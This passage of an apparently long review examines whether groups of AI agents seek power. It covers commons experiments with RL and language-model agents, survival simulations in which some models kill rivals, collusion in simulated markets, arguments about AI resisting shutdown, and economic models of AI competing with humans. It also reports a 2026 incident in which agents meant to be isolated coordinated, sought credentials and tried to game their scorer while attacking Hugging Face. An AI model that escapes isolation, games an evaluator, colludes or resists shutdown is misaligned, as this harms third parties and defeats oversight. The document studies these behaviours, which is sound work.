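*Rethinking Social Simulation in Open-Population Systems* (2026) criticises such simulators for taking the set of active participants as an input. Close agreement with real data therefore shows only that a simulator can predict what participants say, not who takes part. Before researchers could use one to study power-seeking, they would have to extend it to predict whether an agent keeps its account and stays active.

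## Experiments with groups of AI agents

The models of crowding and contests assume a rule for how agents choose. Experiments replace that rule with programs that learn by trial and error, or with language models, and record what happens when these agents share a resource. Most measure how much the agents collect or how long they last. These measurements are only indirect evidence about power, because an agent can collect a lot now in a way that leaves it able to do less later.

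### Learning to shut others out

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) put twelve agents in a video-game world where the only reward came from collecting apples. Apples grew back faster when more apples were nearby, and never grew back once an area was bare. Each agent learned separately, using the DQN algorithm. Agents could also fire a beam that removed another agent from the game for 25 of the 1,000 steps in a round, but firing it earned no reward.

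At first the agents moved at random, and apples stayed plentiful. After about 900 rounds of training, the agents had become so good at harvesting that they began to strip the map. At the worst point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they acted at random. An agent that trained alone on a small map learned to leave enough apples for more to grow back. In the game of the shared computing pool, two random agents also do better than two optimal ones.

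The harvest began to recover after about 1,500 rounds, as the agents learned to use the beam on one another. This left fewer agents in play at any moment, so the apples had time to grow back, and the total harvest ended slightly above its original level. Late in training, each agent did better by using the beam whatever the others did, but the average harvest would have been highest if only five of the twelve had used it.

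Some agents also gained control of territory. When only one agent had the beam, it guarded a small area and collected more than the others. When all the agents had it and walls divided the map into regions with one entrance each, the first agent to learn to keep others out took most of the apples for a long time. On a map where one region was especially productive, the other agents never caught up.

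These agents learned to exclude others purely as a means of getting apples, which is the kind of behaviour instrumental convergence predicts. But they all had the same goal, so the experiment can't show that exclusion is useful for most goals. The successful agents also gained at the expense of others, so their territories aren't evidence that the group as a whole gained power.

### Language models sharing a stock

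*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) sets a similar problem for language models in a simulation called GovSim. In one version, five copies of the same model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose how much to catch and then talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the lake collapses. If the agents together catch 50 tons a month, the stock recovers to 100 tons each time and each agent collects 120 tons in a year. If they empty the lake in the first month, each gets 20 tons.

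Eight of the thirteen models in the main results never made a shared resource last twelve months. GPT-4o did best, with 53.3% of its groups lasting the full year. Piatti and colleagues attribute most failures to the agents not working out how their catches would affect the stock. Agents that took too much therefore ended up able to do less. The models are from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may plan better.

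The resource lasted significantly longer when a prompt asked agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. But the prompt, as quoted in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), also included the largest catch the stock could sustain. The improvement may have come from this number rather than from moral reasoning.

In another test, a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents that had already had three months to establish a norm. The share of groups that lasted the year fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, but with five runs in each of three scenarios, that is a drop from eight runs to five, which could easily be chance. The average agent's total harvest fell from 66 to about 35. Equality between the agents also fell, from 94 to 72 on a scale where 100 means equal harvests, though the earlier score may be high partly because copies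 with the same instructions tend to ask for similar amounts. The newcomer's greed came from its prompt, so the test shows how a group responds to a greedy agent but not how often agents become greedy.

*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) compares agents prompted to be altruistic with agents prompted to be selfish. Smaller models often survived longer when prompted to be selfish, while altruistic agents sometimes harvested too little and starved. We therefore can't infer that agents prompted to be selfish will destroy their group's resource, or that a group that destroyed its resource was selfish.

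In *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), four language-model agents each produced spare electricity by day, needed electricity at night and shared a reserve. Each agent was instructed to maintain its own supply, with no mention of preserving the reserve. The agents drew the reserve below a sustainable level, which reduced their own later supply. The experiment shows that a group can lose power even when every member is trying to keep its own, but it can't show that agents would try to maintain their supply by default, because these agents were instructed to do so.

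Other groups have underused the resources available to them. In a study by Ezaki and colleagues, language-model agents crowded onto the larger of two servers and left the smaller one idle. Poor coordination explains both the overuse and the underuse, while a tendency to take more and more doesn't describe these groups well.

An agent's high win rate also need not mean that it controls a resource. In Johnson's experiment with seven small language models, a resource that could serve only one agent was overloaded in 91.5% of rounds. Yet agents that acted on their model's forecasts of demand, and belonged to groups of similar agents, won 84.2% of the time. Johnson concludes that some agents benefit from collective failure. But an agent also won by staying away when the resource was overloaded, so one that never tried to use it would have won every such round. The groups were also formed by code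 outside the models, which sorted agents by how closely they followed the forecasts.

Most of these groups are very small. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) studies larger groups by querying a model once instead of in every round. It also simulates users who switch to whichever combination of model and attitude earns the most. If exploiting others earned more, this copying could spread exploitation through a population without any agent seeking power. The paper also mentions a real case of overuse, in which AI companies' crawlers competed to download training data from small code-hosting websites and accidentally knocked some offline.

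### Survival and the wording of the prompt

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed language-model agents on a 30-by-30 grid with scattered energy sources. They based the world on Sugarscape, a simulation from the 1990s in which simple agents compete for food. Moving uses 2 units of energy and staying put uses 1, and an agent that runs out dies. Agents can share energy, kill a neighbour to take its energy, or use 150 units to reproduce.

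In one set of runs, agents could reproduce only while there were fewer than 60 of them. GPT-4o agents shared often and attacked occasionally. Gemini 2.5 Flash agents also attacked, but GPT-4.1-mini agents did not. In a world with two rich patches of energy, the GPT-4.1-mini agents largely stopped moving and accumulating energy once they had plenty and could no longer reproduce, whereas GPT-4o agents kept exploring.

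The highest attack rates come from a much smaller test, in which two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no other energy in the world. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials and two Gemini models in 50%, while the other five models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3% of trials. Killing the other agent gained at most 20 units, enough to stand still for about 20 more steps, so an attack could delay death but gave the agent little power to do anything else.

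The prompt may explain much of this behaviour. In it, Masumori and Ikegami told agents that they would die without energy and that they could "attack and kill" others to get it. Milder wording, such as "eliminate", produced similar results, but the agents still faced a familiar kind of survival story. When the researchers added a sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7%. The sentence did not change what an agent would gain by attacking, so an agent that was only calculating how to survive should have behaved as before.

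Masumori and Ikegami instead suggest that GPT-4o has a genuine survival instinct, which the game sentence suppresses by making the threat seem unreal. The data are too limited to show which conclusion is right. All the percentages are multiples of one-sixth, which suggests six trials per condition, so GPT-4o probably attacked in five trials without the sentence and one with it. If the sentence had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur about 8% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half of the trials with or without the sentence.

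A separate test makes a general survival instinct less plausible. The researchers told agents to collect treasure that lay beyond a lethal poison zone. Four of the eight models obeyed in only a third of trials, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, which killed to survive in half of the scarcity trials, obeyed every time. Even turning back doesn't require a survival instinct, since an agent that expects to die on the way can't expect to collect the treasure.

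Masumori and Ikegami trace the behaviour to human-written training text, which is full of reasoning about survival. An imitated attack takes as much energy from its victim as a calculated one, but this explanation changes what we should predict. If agents are imitating, their behaviour should depend on how closely a situation resembles ones that people write about, rather than on what they stand to gain. An agent that imitates might therefore do nothing to save its expiring cloud account, because the situation doesn't read like a struggle for survival.

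Later simulations remove some of these cues. The prompts in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) contain no advice about strategy, cooperation or survival. They still describe an agent's health, resources and available actions, and every agent runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so imitation and tendencies common to that model remain possible explanations.

In *The Energy Society* (2026), each token (a word or piece of a word) an agent generates uses up part of its budget, and the agent stops when the budget runs out. Agents also recommend actions to one another each day, and when they competed, some of these recommendations served the agent that made them. An agent could perhaps gain power this way with little effort. But smaller models coped unexpectedly well with scarcity, so greater capability didn't guarantee an advantage.

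### Collusion and conventions

Market experiments provide better evidence that a group of agents can gain at the expense of outsiders. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) reviews studies in which language-model agents, each with its own profit goal, sold goods in simulated markets. Some agents divided the market between them and colluded without an explicit agreement.

For example, suppose two sellers have no production costs, and the price is 12 minus the total number of units they sell. At the Nash equilibrium, each sells 4 units at a price of 4 and earns 16. If each sells only 3, the price rises to 6 and each earns 18. The sellers together gain 4, while buyers lose 14 in surplus, which is the value of the goods to them minus what they pay.

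The sellers in this example gain money at the buyers' expense, not at each other's. The studies often had only two sellers and fixed rules for how they interacted, so it is unclear whether such restraint would hold among thousands of agents. One of the studies found that strict enforcement by an institution could curb the collusion.

Groups can also settle on conventions, which give influence to whoever can change them. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 copies of a language model play the same kind of matching game that Flint and colleagues studied, but with ten letters to choose from instead of words. Each copy saw its last five interactions, but its prompt didn't mention a wider group.

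For three of the four models, the whole group agreed on a letter within about 15 rounds, and groups of up to 200 also reached agreement. The researchers then added agents that always chose a different letter. If there were enough of these committed agents, the other agents all switched to their letter; otherwise, both letters stayed in use. Fewer committed agents were needed when the group tended to favour the new letter anyway.

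So a minority can decide what everyone does without a majority of votes or any scarce resource, and its size doesn't show how much influence it has. But the researchers programmed the committed agents never to give in, and agreeing on a letter leaves nobody worse off. The prompt also asked each model to predict a player's next move as an outside observer. The results may therefore reflect how the models expect players in such games to behave, and don't show that agents would seek influence for themselves.

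### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were trying to learn how an automatic scorer would judge their work. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 66 in gaining shared infrastructure or credentials, and 21 in helping other agents. METR used AI agents to classify these interests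 and warns that the results may contain errors.

This looks in some ways like convergence on power. Agents with different tasks sought access that none of the tasks required, and some had only a vague hope that it would be useful. METR judges that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have. But the agents' goals differed less than their tasks did, because they all wanted a pass from what they believed was the same kind of scorer. This shared incentive could explain the attack even if the access would have been useless for most other goals.

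A commenter on Planned Obsolescence, a blog by one of the investigators, offers a simpler explanation, which is that the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and communicating, or influencing the evaluator, became a useful way to do that. This fits METR's evidence, but Omohundro's chess robot comes to resist being switched off for the same reason. The incident can't settle the remaining dispute over whether agents with very different goals would have sought the same access.

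The agents cooperated more readily than self-interested agents would. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, and METR noticed no free-riding. In the earlier argument about groups seeking near-absolute power, an agent that expected a share of the gains did better to let others take the risks. That obstacle seems to have been weak here. One researcher told METR that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain this. Some agents also believed they had already failed, so they had little to lose.

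Nearly all of the agents were copies of one model working on similar tasks, so the incident is closer to one observation than to 700. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, but METR examined only those that had used the message board. We therefore can't treat 700 out of 1,200 as the rate at which agents in general would join such an attack.

### Measuring a group's power directly

None of these studies tests whether a group has become better able to achieve a wide range of goals. An experiment based on the definition of POWER could do so:

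1. Give a group of agents ordinary jobs in a simulated economy where they share computing time, money and permissions with outsiders. The outsiders have their own jobs and could be people or programs. The prompts should not mention survival or power.
2. After a fixed time, save the complete state of the economy.
3. Restart from the saved state many times. Each time, give the whole group a new goal, drawn at random from a wide range, and record how well it does. In separate restarts, give the new goals to the outsiders while the agents continue their original jobs.
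4. Repeat this with saved states from economies where the agents chose at random among the actions available to them.

The group's power can be estimated from its average success at the new goals. Suppose it achieves 60% of them, compared with 50% when it starts from the random agents' states. If the outsiders' success falls from 50% to 40%, the group has gained power and the outsiders have lost it. If their success stays at 50%, the group has gained power without reducing theirs. Giving each agent a different new goal would show how much of the group's power depends on having a common goal.

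The same experiment could test the rival explanations. To detect role-play, researchers could describe the same rules once as a struggle for survival and once in neutral terms. To detect imitation, they could keep the wording the same but make accounts useless for the agents' jobs. Agents that still kept their accounts would probably be doing so out of habit. Comparing groups of copies of one model with groups of different models would show how much of the behavior depends on shared training.

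The experiment would need many more than six trials. If each group attempted only one new goal, researchers would need about 400 groups per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 50% and 60% at the usual 5% significance level. Testing many goals from each saved state would reduce the number of groups needed.

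## Whether competition among AI agents protects or squeezes humans

If ten AI agents each want the same farm, they will bid up its price. This is good for a farmer who owns the land and bad for one who rents it. Writers on AI risk disagree about whether competition among AI agents would protect people or squeeze them out, and the answer depends heavily on whether those people own or rent the resources the agents want.

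### Rivals that keep the law

No single agent in a large population can expect to gain near-absolute power, the prospect Tarsney thinks would tempt agents most. An agent that seized a resource would take it from rival agents as well as from people, so the rivals would have a reason to stop it. More skilled rivals also make fewer mistakes for it to exploit.

In *Prefer Law To Values*, the economist Robin Hanson concludes that people should care more about whether robots obey the law than about what they value. Until robots are vastly more capable than people, he would want them to be peaceful, law-abiding and as capable as possible. For the period after that, Foresight Institute's piece of the same title quotes his comparison of people to retirees choosing a country, who have few skills to sell and so mainly need neighbours who respect their property. If robots use the same law among themselves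 as with people, Hanson expects even a modest human income to buy a comfortable life in such a rich economy. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, he adds that older generations could pay younger ones, under enforceable contracts, to preserve particular loyalties. He thinks this would be easier and safer than proving that AI systems and all their successors will have benign values.

Agents that own property also have something to lose if property stops being secure. The blogger guive argues in *The case for AI property rights* that agents thinking of expropriating humans would have to wonder whether they would be next.

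*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) gives the most detailed version of this argument. It considers AI systems that are at least as capable as people and have goals that partly conflict with ours. Under current law, such a system belongs to a company. If its goals overlap with the company's by 40%, the company does better to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. The system can foresee this and has a reason to resist, which gives people a stronger reason to shut it down. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best to disempower the other, although both would be better off at peace.

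Threatening to punish the system adds little, because it already expects to be shut down. A legal right not to be shut down is also weak, since people can't credibly promise to respect it as AI systems become more capable. Salib and Goldstein propose instead that AI systems be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. Billions of small trades would make peace more profitable than war, whereas a contract not to destroy one another would be worthless because nobody would be left to enforce it.

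An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose each side gets 3 if both keep the peace and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each side then does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Now suppose peace also allows trade worth 0.1 to each side in every period, starting immediately. With a discount factor of γ, this adds 0.1/(1 − γ) to the value of peace. At γ = 0.95, peace is worth 5, so neither side gains by attacking a peaceful partner. The same is true for any γ above 0.9. Far-sightedness, which gave the agent in the single-agent theorems a reason to avoid shutdown, gives both sides a reason to keep the peace here.

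Trade makes peace possible in this example but doesn't guarantee it, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking (a payoff of 1 instead of 0). The agents must also optimize strongly enough to choose the higher payoff reliably. Under the logit rule with λ = 0.2, a side that expects peace would still attack 45% of the time, even though peace gives it 5 and attacking gives it 4.

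A more basic objection is that agents could respect one another's property without respecting ours. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* (If Anyone Builds It) points out that nobody considers a farmer a thief for collecting his hens' eggs. Legal systems have also protected some groups of people and excluded others for centuries without collapsing. The objection is strongest if agents hold property separately from people. If most agents work for companies with human shareholders, taking what people own would also damage what the agents use, and the agents would find it harder to agree on whose property to stop respecting.

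### Competition that leaves people behind

Competition among AI agents could squeeze humans even if no agent attacks them. Dan Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that natural selection acts on any systems that compete and vary, and that it typically favours selfish ones. AI agents that pursue their own interests with little regard for people may therefore be more likely to persist. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) calls a trait selfish if it expands AI systems' influence at people's expense, so an agent can count as selfish without having a selfish motive. For example, an AI system that helps people build more intelligent but less interpretable systems counts as selfish, because people then have less control.

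The AI researcher Andrew Critch describes how this could happen in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In his main story, companies buy software that does most of a manager's job, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another, until they can operate without anyone outside their network. They sell people cheap goods for a long time, which makes it hard to show that they are doing harm. Eventually they use up resources that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

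Critch tells two versions of a story, one in which software replaces managers first and one in which it replaces engineers first, and both end the same way. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, and it may be easier to change the whole group's plan than to keep one member away. Correcting a single company or AI system may likewise not be enough if competitive pressure keeps pushing the others the same way.

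Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gradual Disempowerment* why people have had influence over the economy until now. Companies need people as workers, and those workers then have money to spend on what they want. About 60% of US GDP pays for human labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI systems replace most workers, those workers lose that income by default. Companies that insist on close human oversight also lose business to companies that don't.

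Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich or become richer but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

This argument requires capable AI systems but, as Kulveit and colleagues stress, not coordinated power-seeking. An agent with almost no preference for keeping its own account could still replace a worker. Competition could therefore squeeze humans even if none of the power-seeking theorems applied to the agents involved.

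### Humans as contenders

Suppose one person competes with N AI agents for a prize worth V in a Tullock contest, where each contender's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. Each unit of effort costs an AI agent 1 and the person *c*. Someone with effort *x*, when total effort is X, can expect to gain

V · x/X − cx.

The person adds effort until another unit would cost as much as it adds to the expected prize, which is where V(X − x)/X² = c. If p = x/X is the person's chance of winning, this gives

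p = 1 − cX/V.

By the same reasoning, each AI agent's chance is 1 − X/V. The chances of all N + 1 contenders add up to 1, so X/V = N/(N + c). The person's chance is therefore

p = 1 − cN/(N + c) = (c − (c − 1)N)/(N + c).

If the person's costs are 20% higher than the agents', *c* is 1.2 and p = (1.2 − 0.2N)/(N + 1.2). After paying for the effort, the person keeps p²V on average. For a prize of 100, the results are:

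| AI agents | Person's chance of winning | Person keeps on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 20.7 |
| 2 | 25% | 6.3 |
| 5 | 3% | 0.1 |
| 6 or more | 0 | 0 |

Six AI agents competing only with one another spend a total of 83.3 on a prize of 100. At that level, the person's first unit of effort would add 100/83.3 = 1.2 to their expected prize, which is exactly what that unit costs them. With more agents, the person would lose money by entering, so they would stay out even if no agent tried to exclude them.

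In general, the person drops out once N reaches c/(c − 1). Someone whose costs are only 1% higher than the agents' drops out once there are 101 agents, so even a tiny disadvantage would be enough to push a person out against thousands. A small advantage also lasts, however many agents enter. Someone whose costs are 20% lower than the agents', for example, always has more than a 20% chance of winning.

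Weak optimization makes the squeeze worse here. In the earlier example, 1,000 weak agents with ample budgets together spent about 5,100 on a prize of 100. Until the agents ran out of money, a person could compete profitably only if their costs were about one-fiftieth of the agents' costs.

### Humans as owners

Now suppose a person owns the resource and auctions it to N AI agents. Each agent values the resource at an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. The price rises until only one agent is left. An agent does best to stay in until the price reaches its own value, so the winner pays the second-highest value.

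On average, N random numbers divide the range from 0 to 1 into N + 1 equal gaps. Two of these gaps lie above the second-highest number, so the average price is

1 − 2/(N + 1) = (N − 1)/(N + 1).

The owner receives an average of 1/3 with two bidders and 9/11, or about 0.82, with ten. The competition that drives out a human who is trying to win a resource gives a human who owns it most of what it is worth to the winner.

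This result doesn't depend on skilled bidding. If the agents drop out at random prices between 0 and 1, the average price is still (N − 1)/(N + 1). But with ten such bidders, the winner pays an average of 0.82 for something worth an average of only 0.5 to it, so the owner would soon lose these customers. If the bidders are copies with identical jobs, they may all value the resource equally. The price then equals this common value, which averages 1/2 whether there are two copies or a thousand.

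In the same auction, people who have to buy do worse as more AI agents bid. A human buyer who values the resource at 0.9 outbids two AI agents 81% of the time, but ten only 35% of the time. If the resource is land or electricity, that buyer might be a tenant or a small business.

Competition among AI agents helps people as buyers of things the agents can produce in quantity. In the earlier market where the price was 12 minus the number of units sold, two competing sellers charged 4, and ten would charge about 1.1. But cheap software does little for someone who can't afford housing, and people need an income to buy even cheap goods.

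### When bidders collude

Ten bidders who coordinate can leave the bidding to the member that values the resource most. They then share an average gain of about 0.91, ten times what they would gain by competing. This arrangement is easy to maintain in an auction with rising prices, because a member that bid against the chosen member would have to outbid one that values the resource more. The main difficulty is finding out which member values the resource most, since each has a reason to exaggerate.

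The owner's loss depends on how many independent groups remain:

| Behaviour of ten bidders | Average price |
|---|---|
| All compete | 0.82 |
| Two groups of five, which compete with each other | 0.76 |
| A group of nine competes with one outsider | 0.49 |
| All ten collude | 0 |
| All ten collude, but the owner sets a minimum price of 0.79 | 0.72 |

Two groups of equal size protect the owner almost as well as ten separate bidders. A minimum price also helps a lot, but the owner has to know what the resource is worth to the bidders. The owner also has to be able to wait, since in this example the resource goes unsold one time in eleven, so someone who must sell land to pay for food can't rely on a minimum price.

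Language-model sellers colluded in the market studies, which suggests that this risk is real, though the studies are only indirect evidence about large groups of bidders. In the attack on Hugging Face, hundreds of copies of one model cooperated. An owner who sees ten bidders from one developer should therefore ask whether they are really competing with each other.

Owners must also be able to make the winner pay. If a bidder could take the resource without paying, it would compare the price with the expected penalty for theft. At an average price of 1/3, an expected penalty slightly above 1/3 would make paying worthwhile. With ten bidders, the penalty would have to be above 0.82. More competition therefore makes ownership more valuable but also harder to protect. The losing bidders may help by reporting the theft, because they too lose the chance to buy, unless they are colluding with the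 thief.

### What competition selects for

Selection makes a population more selfish only if agents differ in selfishness, selfish agents spread faster, and their copies inherit the trait. Suppose 10% of agents are selfish, and each leaves 10% more copies than other agents. If copies always inherit the trait, selfish agents make up 90% of the population after about 46 rounds of copying.

If developers retrain half of all new copies from scratch in each round, and 10% of the retrained agents turn out selfish, the selfish share settles at about 11%. Developers regularly replace their models, and the copies of a single model give selection little variation to act on, so the first case may be less realistic than the near-perfect copying of software suggests. Selection could still act on companies' training methods if companies imitate whichever competitor earns the most.

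Which traits selection favours also depends on who does the selecting. Breeders have made dogs much tamer than wolves, and customers who can easily drop a harmful agent would likewise favour safe ones. Hendrycks's argument is more persuasive where the harm falls on someone other than the customer. In those cases, a law can change which traits are profitable. If selfishness earned an agent 10% more, fines that averaged the same amount would cancel the gain.

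Critch's story faces a similar objection. An automated company can be as productive as its rivals and still pay its profits to people, so the story needs a reason why those payments would stop. One possible reason is that companies that pay out less can reinvest more and grow faster.

This process could be slow. Suppose automated companies earn 10% a year on their capital. Half of them reinvest everything, while the other half pay a tenth of their earnings to people and grow by 9%. It takes about 240 years for the second group's share of total capital to fall from 50% to 10%. During that time, their payments to people grow by 9% a year.

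This is relative disempowerment, because people lose influence while getting richer. But if land prices rose 10% a year, the payments would buy about 0.9% less land every year. People who already owned their land could live with this for a long time, but tenants might not be able to.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) finds that these scenarios explicitly or implicitly assume uninterrupted progress in AI alongside gradual disempowerment. If progress stalled, or people changed the rules partway through, an initial fall in human influence need not lead to a complete loss of it.

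### Wages and the price of land

Most people live mainly on earnings from work, so the outcome for them depends largely on wages. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which computers can do all valuable work and total computing power keeps growing. If α units of computing power can replace a worker, and each unit produces output worth A, nobody will pay the worker more than αA. For example, if $20,000 of computing could do a year of someone's work, that person's annual wage could not rise above $20,000, however rich the economy became.

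Human work keeps some value in this model because it frees computing power for other uses, but its share of total income tends to zero. Restrepo estimates that replacing one human brain would take between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ operations per second, and multiplies this by billions of people. By comparison, total computing capacity could eventually reach 10⁵⁴ operations per second.

Salib and Goldstein expect people to remain worth trading with because of comparative advantage, even if AI systems are better at everything. An AI system may gain by paying people to do simpler work while it does something more valuable. Restrepo's result is compatible with this argument but makes it less reassuring, because people could always have something to sell and still not earn enough to live on.

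He also proves that total wages would be at least as high as before if computing power and human skill were the only scarce resources. He argues that in a competitive economy, total output can't rise if a small group of workers leaves the automated economy and produces things in the old way. Their current wages must therefore be at least as high as what they could produce on their own.

This reasoning fails if the group also needs land, because it would have to outbid the automated economy for it. Restrepo adds that total income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise, and that humans own these resources too. But some people own far more of them than others. Suppose wages fall from 60 to 40 while rents rise from 40 to 80. Total income from work and land grows by 20%, but a worker who owns no land loses a third of their income.

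Joseph Stiglitz and the economist Anton Korinek reach a similar conclusion in a paper quoted in *Korinek & Stiglitz — AI, Innovator Rents and Non-Distortionary Redistribution*. If land becomes the main limit on growth, real wages fall and the owners of land and similar resources collect all the rents. *The Economics of Transformative AI* explains that computers, robots and human labour could become cheaper relative to energy, food and housing. Marginal Revolution's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) reprints the abstract of a paper by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages can fall even before full automation if machines replace workers faster than the economy accumulates capital. Scarce resources that nobody can reproduce may make the fall worse. Restrepo is more optimistic about such limits because advanced AI could help increase the supply of usable land and energy.

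Near-term estimates show the same gap between workers and owners. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, compares three scenarios for the United States up to 2030, without assigning them probabilities. In the most extreme, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, GDP is 32% higher than it would have been without AI, and labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%.

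These figures imply that, if labour's share would otherwise have stayed at 60%, workers' total income would be about 1% lower than without AI (1.32 × 0.45 = 0.594, compared with 0.60) and income from capital about 80% higher. In cognitive occupations, wages would be 11.5% lower than without AI and nearly one in five workers would be unemployed, while wages in other occupations would be 34% higher. The model doesn't separate computing from other capital or allow for rapid progress in robotics, so it can't show how AI agents and people would compete for electricity or land.

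### Taxing what the agents earn

Governments could share the gains with people who own little. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) examine how governments might fund this at two stages of AI development. In the first, machines replace most workers, but people still consume most of what the economy produces. Taxes on wages then raise little, and taxes on consumption become the main source of revenue. In the second, autonomous AI systems use a growing share of resources for purposes other than human consumption, so even consumption taxes may not raise enough.

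Korinek and Lockwood compare the second stage to harvesting. If people take too much of the AI systems' capital now, less will be left to grow. In a simple version of their model, the best annual tax rate on this capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, often estimated at about 4%. If the AI systems held capital worth 1,000, people would receive 40 in the first year. If the capital would have grown by 10% a year without the tax, it would still grow by about 6% with it, and the payments would grow at the same rate.

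Land is easier to tax because a tax on unimproved land doesn't reduce the amount of land. The government can therefore collect part of the higher rents without discouraging production. If it passed the revenue on to tenants, they could benefit from the same bidding that raises their rents.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that governments would keep doing this. A state has much less reason to listen to its citizens if it is funded mainly by taxes on AI profits than if it depends on their work and taxes. Companies that benefit from automation could also use their wealth to influence the rules. Korinek and Lockwood recommend preparing before wages fall, for instance by creating public investment funds that own shares in AI companies or by spreading ownership of those companies widely. People would then already own some of the capital that replaced their work, though they would still need courts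 and governments to protect what they owned.
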